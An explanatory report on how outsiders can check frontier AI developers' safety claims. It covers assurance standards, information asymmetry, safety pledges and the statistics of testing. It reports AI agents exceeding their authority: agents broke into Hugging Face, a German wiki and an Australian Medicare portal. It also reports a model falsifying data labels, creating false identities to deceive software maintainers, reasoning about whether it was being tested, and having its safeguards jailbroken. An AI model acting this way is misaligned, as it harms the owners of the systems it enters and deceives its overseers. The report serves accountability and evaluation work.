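# Frontier AI assurance: evidence of safety that outsiders can rely on

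## What is frontier AI assurance, and who needs it?

Frontier AI assurance is the work of giving people outside an AI company good reason to believe, or to doubt, the company's claims about the safety and security of its most capable systems. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, roughly those within a year of the best. Developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A relying party is anyone outside the developer who must make a decision based on its safety claims, such as a bank choosing a model or the insurer that covers the bank. Relying parties have mostly had to take the developer's word, although by early December 2026 the large US developers had agreed, under a voluntary White House accord, to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

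The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, document, product or organisation. Communicating matters because a test result that stays inside a company gives no assurance to anyone outside it.

The idea of holding AI developers to claims that outsiders can check took shape in April 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that published ethics principles were not enough. The first of its ten recommendations was a task force on third-party auditing. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, left the company in 2024 and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that launched publicly on 15 January 2026 (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates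 nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI promotes outside audits of frontier developers but does not plan to conduct them, apart from some pilots that Brundage announced in *The Launch of AVERI*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long paper released alongside the launch, sets out definitions and a design for such audits. It is advocacy as well as analysis, and several of its authors work for evaluators, a testing company or an AI insurer.

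### Claims, evidence and checks

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. The evidence doesn't have to amount to mathematical proof, but it must be enough to make the statement probable or improbable. "We take safety seriously" does not meet this definition. A developer's statement to a bank that "with its safeguards on, this model gives no substantial help with a serious cyberattack" does, because it could be false and someone could check it.

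Accountants have the most developed vocabulary for examining evidence. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, defines evidence as the information a practitioner uses to reach a conclusion. It distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence, which is its quantity, from its appropriateness, which is its quality. A model's answers to a thousand test questions that it may already have seen in training would be plentiful but poor evidence.

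The practitioner also needs criteria, meaning benchmarks against which to measure the subject. As the UK government puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The developer's claim lacks clear criteria. It leaves unclear whether help must be substantial compared with a search engine or with a competent friend, and whether a serious attack means shutting down a hospital or defacing a shop's website. Until somebody settles such questions, two honest checkers can test the same model and disagree.

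Evaluation, verification and audit are different kinds of checking. Brundage and colleagues (2026) define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether one specific claim is true. For example, counting how many hacking exercises a model can complete is evaluation, while confirming that the developer ran the exercises it reported, on the model it named, is verification. An audit can include both. In an audit, a qualified outside party systematically examines evidence and reaches a conclusion about stated claims or standards.

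That conclusion distinguishes an auditor from an evaluator, who may only report results. Similarly, the accountants' standard does not count consulting as assurance, nor "agreed-upon procedures", in which an accountant performs a fixed list of checks and reports the findings without an overall opinion. Much outside testing of AI models resembles agreed-upon procedures, because the tester reports what the model did and leaves the reader to work out whether it is safe enough.

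### Taking the example claim apart

The developer's sentence to the bank looks like one statement about one model. At least four things have to hold before it is true.

| Part of the claim | What must be true | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its hacking ability with safeguards off is no greater than the developer measured, and the model on sale is the one the developer tested | The tests covered an earlier version |
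| The safeguards | Refusal training, filters and monitoring keep that ability from an attacker who is trying to get round them | The attacker splits the job into harmless-looking requests in separate chats |
| The deployed configuration | The bank's copy runs with the same filters, tools and settings as the tested one | The developer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the test |
| The company | It keeps the safeguards running, knows which versions are in use and protects the model from theft | A thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs them without safeguards |

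A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability or because its safeguards prevent misuse. If a model is very bad at hacking, weak filters hardly matter, but the safety of a model that hacks well depends on them. A relying party should therefore ask which argument the developer is making, because each requires different evidence. Tests with the safeguards off can show whether the model lacks the capability, and determined attempts to break the safeguards can show how well they protect against misuse.

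Outsiders most easily forget a system's configuration. Brundage and colleagues list settings that can change a system's risk even when the underlying model stays the same, including the developer's standing instructions to the model, the routing of requests between models, memory, rate limits and access to tools. Developers also make versions for particular customers, sometimes with different guardrails. A finding about the public chatbot may therefore be of little use to the bank in judging the product it is buying.

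The same paper points out that a developer can defend its public service well while leaving its stored weights exposed. At least two frontier developers have already had research-related intellectual property stolen. The paper uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one component correctly and then drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole. To avoid this, it recommends treating the company as the main unit of analysis. That makes sense for theft and undisclosed models, but it makes an audit much larger, and a bank with one narrow use in mind may reasonably want a smaller one.

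### First, second and third parties

Assurance depends on who does the checking as well as how they do it. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three parties. The first party is generally the supplier, the second is generally the purchaser or user, and the third is an independent body with no interest in the transactions between the other two. Government has a separate role in NIST's scheme, tied to regulatory requirements.

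For the example claim, the developer's own security team does first-party checking when it tries to make the model help with an attack. The bank does second-party checking if its staff try the same thing before signing the contract. The staff have good reason to test honestly, but they normally see only what any customer sees. An independent firm would do third-party checking. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found problems that developers then fixed.

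"Third-party" describes a relationship, not the quality of the work. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government estimated that more than 524 companies were selling AI assurance in Britain, and admitted that the quality of what they sold was unclear. Third-party specialists were a relatively small part of that market. The national accreditation service had not accredited any of the organisations that issued certificates of competence in the field. Assurance firms also complained that clients would not show them enough. An independent outsider who sees only the public product can miss the same things the bank misses.

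### What developers publish about themselves

Most of the public evidence comes from documents that developers write. The best known is the system card, in which a developer reports the tests and safeguards of a newly released model and chooses what to include. For the example claim, the scores on hacking exercises would appear there. Outside evaluators often contribute some of the results. But in a survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that cards sometimes mention evaluators only in the abstract or leave them unnamed, and often omit details of method. A reader may learn that "external experts" tested the model, but not how long they had or whether the safeguards were on.

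A safety framework is more a promise than a report. In it, the developer says which safeguards it will apply when a model reaches certain capabilities, such as being able to give real help to an attacker. The company also writes this document itself, and can change it. Few outsiders have been in a position to check whether a company did what it promised. In the same survey, outside assessors focused on models and relatively rarely looked at safeguards, controls on the wider platform or safety culture. The promises also have gaps. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta with four kinds of risk. They judged that the policies fully covered information security but only partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as emotional dependence.

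In a risk report, the developer argues how large a particular danger is, given its models and precautions at the time. This is close to a safety case, the structured argument that engineers in other industries use to justify a system as safe enough. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest level of their proposed scale, but they also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. These statements are consistent only if the METR review is read as a beginning, in which an outsider assessed the developer's reasoning on one subject. That is more than a system card offers, but much less than an examination of the company.

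### What a bank, a regulator, an insurer and an investor need

The bank has the narrowest question, which is whether the version it is buying will work as the developer promised, without hidden risks, once connected to the bank's own systems and its customers' data. The bank also wants a record showing that it took care. Brundage and colleagues note that the legal standard of care for deploying frontier AI remains unsettled, so a buyer may later be accused of negligence for a decision that looked reasonable at the time. An independent assessment done before the purchase would help the bank defend itself.

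A regulator has to ask about things the bank will never use, including models that the developer uses only internally. It needs to know whether the company obeyed the law and its own stated policies and, after an accident, what happened and who was responsible. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues gave the example of a regulator trying to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car crash, and wondering what standard to apply to the manufacturer's safety claims. The regulator could not answer either question from launch-day test scores, so it needs logs and records of decisions.

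Insurers need to compare clients, because they set premiums according to how much riskier one client is than another. A careful study of a single model, in a format nobody else uses, gives them little help. Brundage and colleagues recall that early insurance against cyberattacks struggled until standardised security assessments supplied enough data. Some insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from cover altogether. What an insurer needs to know also depends on the client. An insurer covering the developer must consider every customer at once, while one covering the bank needs to know about one deployment and the model underneath.

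An investor is exposed to risks across the whole company for years. A theft of model weights or a public disaster could destroy much of the investment's value, even if every product on sale was safe when the investment was made. Kahn writes that a publicly listed developer could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the US securities regulator for failing to employ auditors if something goes wrong and its share price falls. A company's own good behaviour only partly protects its investors, because an accident at a rival can set back the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power.

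A single document that answered all of these questions would be very long and too sensitive to publish, because some of what a regulator needs, such as exactly how a filter recognises a dangerous request, would help an attacker get past the filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a full report for the company's board and executives, and in some cases for regulators, with a shorter or redacted version for everyone else. They also warn against using a single standard of rigour for every purpose, since it would be too weak where the parties have little reason to trust each other, or too burdensome for an ordinary purchase.

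### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of rigour in assurance, reasonable and limited. The levels differ in how much engagement risk the practitioner accepts, meaning the chance of giving a clean conclusion about information that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, under the standard that the Malaysian Institute of Accountants republished, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

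The wording of the conclusion also differs. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, published by the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, explains that a reasonable-assurance conclusion is positive, saying that in the auditor's opinion the statement is reasonably stated. A limited-assurance conclusion is negative, saying that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the statement is materially wrong. For the example claim, a reasonable-assurance conclusion would be "In our opinion this model, with its safeguards on, gives no substantial help with a serious cyberattack", which commits the auditor to a view. A limited-assurance conclusion would be "We ran these tests for three weeks and found nothing to contradict the claim". This commits the auditor to much less, and its value depends almost entirely on what the tests were. ICAEW says the risk never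 falls to nil, so neither conclusion can give absolute assurance.

Limited assurance works well in its most familiar use, the review of a listed company's half-year accounts. The reviewer mostly questions managers and compares the figures with expectations. ICAEW says this is enough because the same firm has usually audited the annual accounts and knows the company's controls, and because double-entry bookkeeping lets it check one figure against another. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has worked out on a spreadsheet, where there may be no earlier figures to compare with and no second set of entries. Claims about frontier AI are much more like the carbon footprint. The models and the methods of measuring them are new, and there is no equivalent of double entry, so an auditor who relied mainly on questioning managers and looking for unexpected results would learn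 little.

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 extend the accountants' two grades to four. On either scale, the grade measures how sure the auditor is of the conclusion, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

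## Why is a developer's own word not enough?

A developer knows far more about its model than the people who buy, regulate or insure it. Economists call this information asymmetry and have studied its effects on markets since 1970.

### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars as its example. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer offers a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. As they withdraw, the average car on sale gets worse and buyers keep lowering their offers, until in the extreme case only lemons are left. Economists call this adverse selection.

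Suppose that a bank can buy from either of two developers, and that both make the claim about cyberattacks from the previous section. The careful developer's claim is true. The careless developer has barely tested its filters, and its claim is false. With invented figures, a year's contract looks like this:

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the bank | $10 million | $4 million |
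| Developer's cost | $8 million | $3 million |

The careful developer's safeguards cost an extra $5 million and are worth an extra $6 million to the bank, so both sides could gain from a sale. But both developers make the same claim to the bank. If the bank thinks each is equally likely to be the careful one, it will pay at most the average value, $7 million. At that price the careful developer would lose $1 million, so it either leaves the market or saves $5 million by dropping the safeguards. Either way, the bank ends up with a careless supplier, and once it realises this it will offer no more than $4 million.

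More trust would help somewhat. If the bank thought a developer had a two-in-three chance of being careful, it would pay $8 million, which is just enough for a careful developer to break even and carry on. A careless developer would make $5 million at the same price.

The example is exaggerated in one respect. A bank can check for itself whether a model writes good code, and will pay for that, so a careful developer with a good model can stay in business. But the developer will struggle to charge extra for safeguards that the bank can't assess, and those are the easiest thing to cut when competition is fierce.

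Akerlof named guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies for buyers' inability to judge quality. A brand name works best when buyers soon find out what they have bought. A bank could use a model for years without anyone attempting the attack that the model's filters are meant to stop, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. Many victims would also have no contract with the developer, so even a well-informed bank has little reason to pay to protect them.

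### Why firms disclose, and when they stop

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, reached a more hopeful result. They assumed that a firm can keep quiet about its quality but can't lie about it, because buyers can easily check what it says. Suppose three developers' contracts are worth $10 million, $7 million and $4 million to the bank. The best developer discloses its quality because it would otherwise get only the average price. The bank then values the two silent developers at $5.5 million on average, so the middle one gains by disclosing too. Only the worst stays silent, and the bank can infer its quality from its silence. This process, which economists call unravelling, works without a law that compels disclosure, provided that buyers are sceptical and can easily check claims.

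In the example with two developers, the careful one could charge up to $10 million with proof of quality, so it could spend up to $2 million on a convincing check without making a loss. If the check costs $3 million, the careful developer stays out of the market and the bank learns nothing.

The check must also be hard for a careless developer to pass. Suppose careful developers always pass and careless ones pass half the time. A pass then raises the bank's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from one-half to two-thirds. The bank will pay $8 million, which covers the careful developer's costs but not the price of the check. If careless developers pass more than half the time, the careful developer can't stay in business even if the check is free.

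Most safety claims about frontier AI don't meet Grossman and Milgrom's conditions. The bank can't easily find out whether the filters would stop a skilled attacker, so the careless developer can copy the careful one's claim. Laws against false statements deter the careless developer only if someone can show that its claim is false. The bank also doesn't know what the developer knows, so it can't tell whether a developer that publishes no test result is hiding a bad one or never ran the test.

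### What the developer wants, and what it can know

A developer has a large financial interest in the result of its own safety tests. It usually designs the tests, runs them and decides whether the results allow a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives the chief executive and one designated officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, although some cases also need the board's approval. The policy acknowledges that work on safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Nobody has to lie for this to affect the evidence. A team under pressure to release can stop testing at the first reassuring result, or look much harder for flaws in a worrying test than in a comforting one. (Outside auditors have conflicts of interest too, starting with who pays them.)

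Even an honest developer may sincerely believe its model is safe but lack evidence that should convince a regulator. Anthropic (2026) described this problem for biological weapons in a post introducing version 3.0 of its policy. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests alone don't strongly support the claim that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

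A developer may not know what its own systems have done. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and that OpenAI did not learn of this until a week later.

### Scoring developers from outside

Several groups have tried to measure how closely developers' conduct matches their words. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored how much companies publish about building, testing and distributing their main models. The Future of Life Institute, a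 non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asks outside experts to grade companies' safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the broadest of these assessments.

| | Companies | Measure | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024 | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
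| Wan and colleagues | 13 | 100 indicators | Reports from seven companies; the team's own search for the other six | Average 41 out of 100; IBM highest at 95, xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts | Public material and a voluntary company survey | Anthropic highest at C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

In the commitments study, two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. A zero meant that the search had found no adequate public evidence. Except in one commitment, on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish how they kept their word, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment.

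The pattern of scores is more informative than the ranking. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

High scores can also be misleading. The average for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-made content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images met the indicators automatically. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct contradicted it, partly because the commitment was too vague to determine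 what would count as keeping it.

The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that fall may have come from harder questions, because the team rewrote the indicators, and from companies scored for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less than before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

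Wan and colleagues found that companies report many evaluations but often give too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

These scores also count against the unravelling theory of disclosure, which predicts that IBM's score of 95 would put pressure on xAI, which scored 14, to publish more. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than other customers do, but the index doesn't test that explanation.

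The Safety Index relies more on judgement, so its reviewers can say that a policy is poor, whereas a checklist can only record that it exists. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which concerns control over much more advanced systems. The reviewers still relied on public material and what companies chose to disclose in the survey. All three projects could identify missing or weak policies, but none had the access to detect whether a developer had published a good policy and then ignored it.

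### A pledge that changed

Even a clear promise lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with a narrower one.

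Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It makes no commitment to delay in a close race where some competitors are careless, which is probably the most likely situation.

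The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. Anthropic also says that its tests gave less clear answers than it expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections alone.

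These are serious reasons, and the company published them. The new version also requires it to publish risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review them. But the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regarded developers' safety commitments in general as worthless.

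The critics have a point about how the original pledge read. Anthropic now says that in 2023 it already expected some later protections to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped governments would have joined the effort by then. Outsiders who took the pledge at face value were relying on that hope without knowing it.

A relying party had no say in the change, whatever its merits. Anthropic's chief executive and responsible officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. By the end of May 2026 the company had issued three further versions. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Anthropic's new promise of outside review also leaves room for judgement, because review is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information, and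 the company decides whether a model is that capable. In February it said its current models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots.

### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

Developers also control when outsiders learn that something has gone wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

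| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, an internal system without the usual public safeguards, retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing "billions" of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
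| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

The delay lasted nearly twelve weeks and had two causes. For most of the first eight weeks, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach, and better monitoring would shorten that part of the delay. For at least the last four, it knew and did not tell the government. Shortening that part depends on what the company chooses to do, or what somebody can require it to do.

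OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, he said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Four weeks is a long time to leave a known vulnerability in somebody else's server, though there is some sense in waiting for facts, since a vague warning can cause alarm and waste investigators' time. Kwon also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

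The government's own systems failed to detect the break-in, and the prime minister's office heard of it only nine days after OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine both the missed detection and the late notice. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. Services Australia could inspect its own servers, but OpenAI held the records of what the agent had been trying to do.

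A second case suggests that the Medicare delay was not unique. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had not disclosed that a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks.

### What developers have good reason to keep secret

Developers reply that they can't publish everything, and for some information they are right. Anthropic gives four grounds for removing material from its public risk reports: meeting any legal duties, such as export controls or contracts with other companies; protecting trade secrets, including its training methods; withholding information that someone could use to cause harm; and protecting personal privacy. Security is the clearest case, because a full account of who can reach a model's weights, and through which systems,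 would help customers judge the protection but would also help a thief.

Wang and colleagues accept that fully disclosing how companies protect model weights could undermine that protection. They also point out that at least one company had published enough to meet all three of their indicators on weight protection, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

Legitimate secrecy further weakens the hopeful theory of unravelling, which depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. If careful developers also have good reasons to stay silent, buyers who assume the worst will treat them unfairly, while buyers who give everyone the benefit of the doubt will protect careless developers. A developer may say "We can't discuss this for security reasons" to protect a strong defence or to hide a weak one, and outsiders can't tell which.

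A developer can get round this by showing the sensitive material to outsiders without publishing it. When its policy requires outside review, Anthropic commits to giving reviewers a complete or almost complete risk report and letting them comment publicly on the report's reasoning and on whether the redactions are reasonable. A relying party would learn more from this than from a redacted report alone, although the company chooses the reviewers.

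Publishing more would still be worthwhile. Details of test methods would let other researchers find mistakes, and dated copies of old policies show when a promise has changed. But the developer would still choose which results to include, and a careless developer could produce a document of the same length and format as a careful one. A bank without the staff or access to repeat the tests would be no better able to tell which developer was careful. A developer also can't publish what it hasn't found. A longer system card in July would not have mentioned the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's security team had not yet discovered it.

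## What can testing a model prove, and what can it not?

An outsider who tests a model doesn't have to rely on the results the developer chose to publish. But any test covers only some tasks, under particular conditions. A bank that buys the model will use it in conditions nobody tried, and an attacker will look for the cases the testers missed.

### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

Tests can measure what a model is able to do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold.

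Capability tests aim to find the most a model can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures hacking ability partly on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. One range takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This proved that the model could carry out a long attack, but not that it could break into a bank's network. According to AISI, the ranges are small, undefended networks. Each exercise also starts with the intruder already inside.

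Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to do harm. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and counted how often it falsified data labels. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections withstand attack. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which AISI's experts attacked the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. They found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works on many requests, and used it to get prohibited answers to the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

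A good result on one kind of test doesn't carry over to another. A model that never attacks anyone on its own initiative may still help a criminal who asks. A bank that plans to let a model work unsupervised on the bank's systems needs evidence about the model's tendencies as well as its safeguards.

### One test, from access to report

Governments do some of the most thorough testing before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs these tests. Its parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to them. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* dates the agreements to 5 May 2026 and notes that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets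 testers see abilities that refusals would hide. Tom's Hardware reported that every major US developer now takes part, since OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements dating from 2024. Participation is voluntary. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

In 2026, for example, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. AISI could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The testers wanted to know what Astra would do when stuck on a hard hacking exercise, and in particular whether it would try a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people download. Models had recently done this to real open-source projects.

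The testers told Astra to solve the exercise in a setting where earlier attempts had failed and somebody appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet by generating the replies to Astra's commands, so Astra could not reach any real system. In some runs, Astra created false identities to deceive the maintainers of a software project, or first made useful contributions to win their trust.

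When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. This comparison is probably the most useful part of the test for a customer, because it shows that clear instructions prevent most of the behaviour but can't be the only protection.

Astra's written reasoning provided evidence that the counts couldn't. In a group of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra always considered what it was allowed to do, and still often went beyond it. It also frequently considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes spotted genuine mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the target is fake, its attacks are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. AISI couldn't yet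 tell whether this was the case. It noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated and then gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

OpenAI published AISI's main findings in the system card on 3 September, the day it announced the release. In its own post on 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the 29.2% with the 12% in the system card requires checking which instructions and outcomes each figure covers.

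In the system card, OpenAI summarised Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI looked at one kind of task and found that Astra behaved worse. These findings can both be true because OpenAI averaged over many kinds of task, but a customer who read only OpenAI's summary would have missed the case AISI found.

### What 300 clean trials allow

Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a cyberattack 300 times and it never gives any. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

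(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for 300 trials with no failures it is about 1%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
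| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that completes 300 trials without a failure may have a true failure rate far below one in a hundred. But a model that does fail once in a hundred times would still get through all 300 about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, which is practical only for short, cheap tests that a computer can score.

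Apollo's experiment shows that a bound for one prompt may not hold for another. In 20,000 control runs, the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, and Astra falsified nothing, which gives a bound of 0.015% for that prompt. In the baseline runs the rate was 0.17%, more than ten times as high and equivalent to 1,700 failures in a million uses. A tester who had run only the control prompt would have had no evidence of the higher baseline rate.

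The trials must also be independent. Three hundred rewordings of the same request may amount to little more than one trial, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. The tester must also recognise failures. If the grader, often another AI model, catches only half of the harmful answers, 300 trials with no detected failures are still consistent with a failure rate of 2%.

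For a test result to remain valid, the product must also stay the same. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it completed the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. A difference that small could easily be luck, but the newer version also completed a second range that no model had solved before. A customer therefore needs proof that the model in use is the one that was tested, which is a separate technical problem.

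### Attackers don't behave like a random sample

The 3/*n* bound applies to ordinary use only if the trials resemble it. Attackers break that assumption by searching for an unusual request that makes the model fail, then reusing and sharing it. Once a universal jailbreak is circulating, the failure rate for anyone who has it may be close to 100%, even if the average across all users is tiny. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for generating such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

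Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of one set of hidden malicious instructions, the kind an attacker might place in a web page for an AI agent to read. That is a big improvement on an earlier model's 96.23%, but at Astra's rate a million attempts would still produce about 2,100 successes.

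A better safeguard test therefore reports the effort and resources needed to bypass the safeguards. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker gets several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. In its playbook, OpenAI recommends matching the test to the attacker, so a claim about expert misuse requires testing with the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, including any custom software that an expert would build. An insurer learns more from "Our testers needed six weeks and a specialist team" than from an average refusal rate, although a cleverer team might have needed only a day.

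### Finding a danger and finding none

A single confirmed success can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failure to find one may only mean that the testers tested it the wrong way. If a model completes an attack 30% of the time, a tester who makes only three attempts has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, matters even more than the number of attempts. OpenAI's playbook cites AISI tests in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that score was only a lower bound on what the model could do. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result just by testing with a small token budget.

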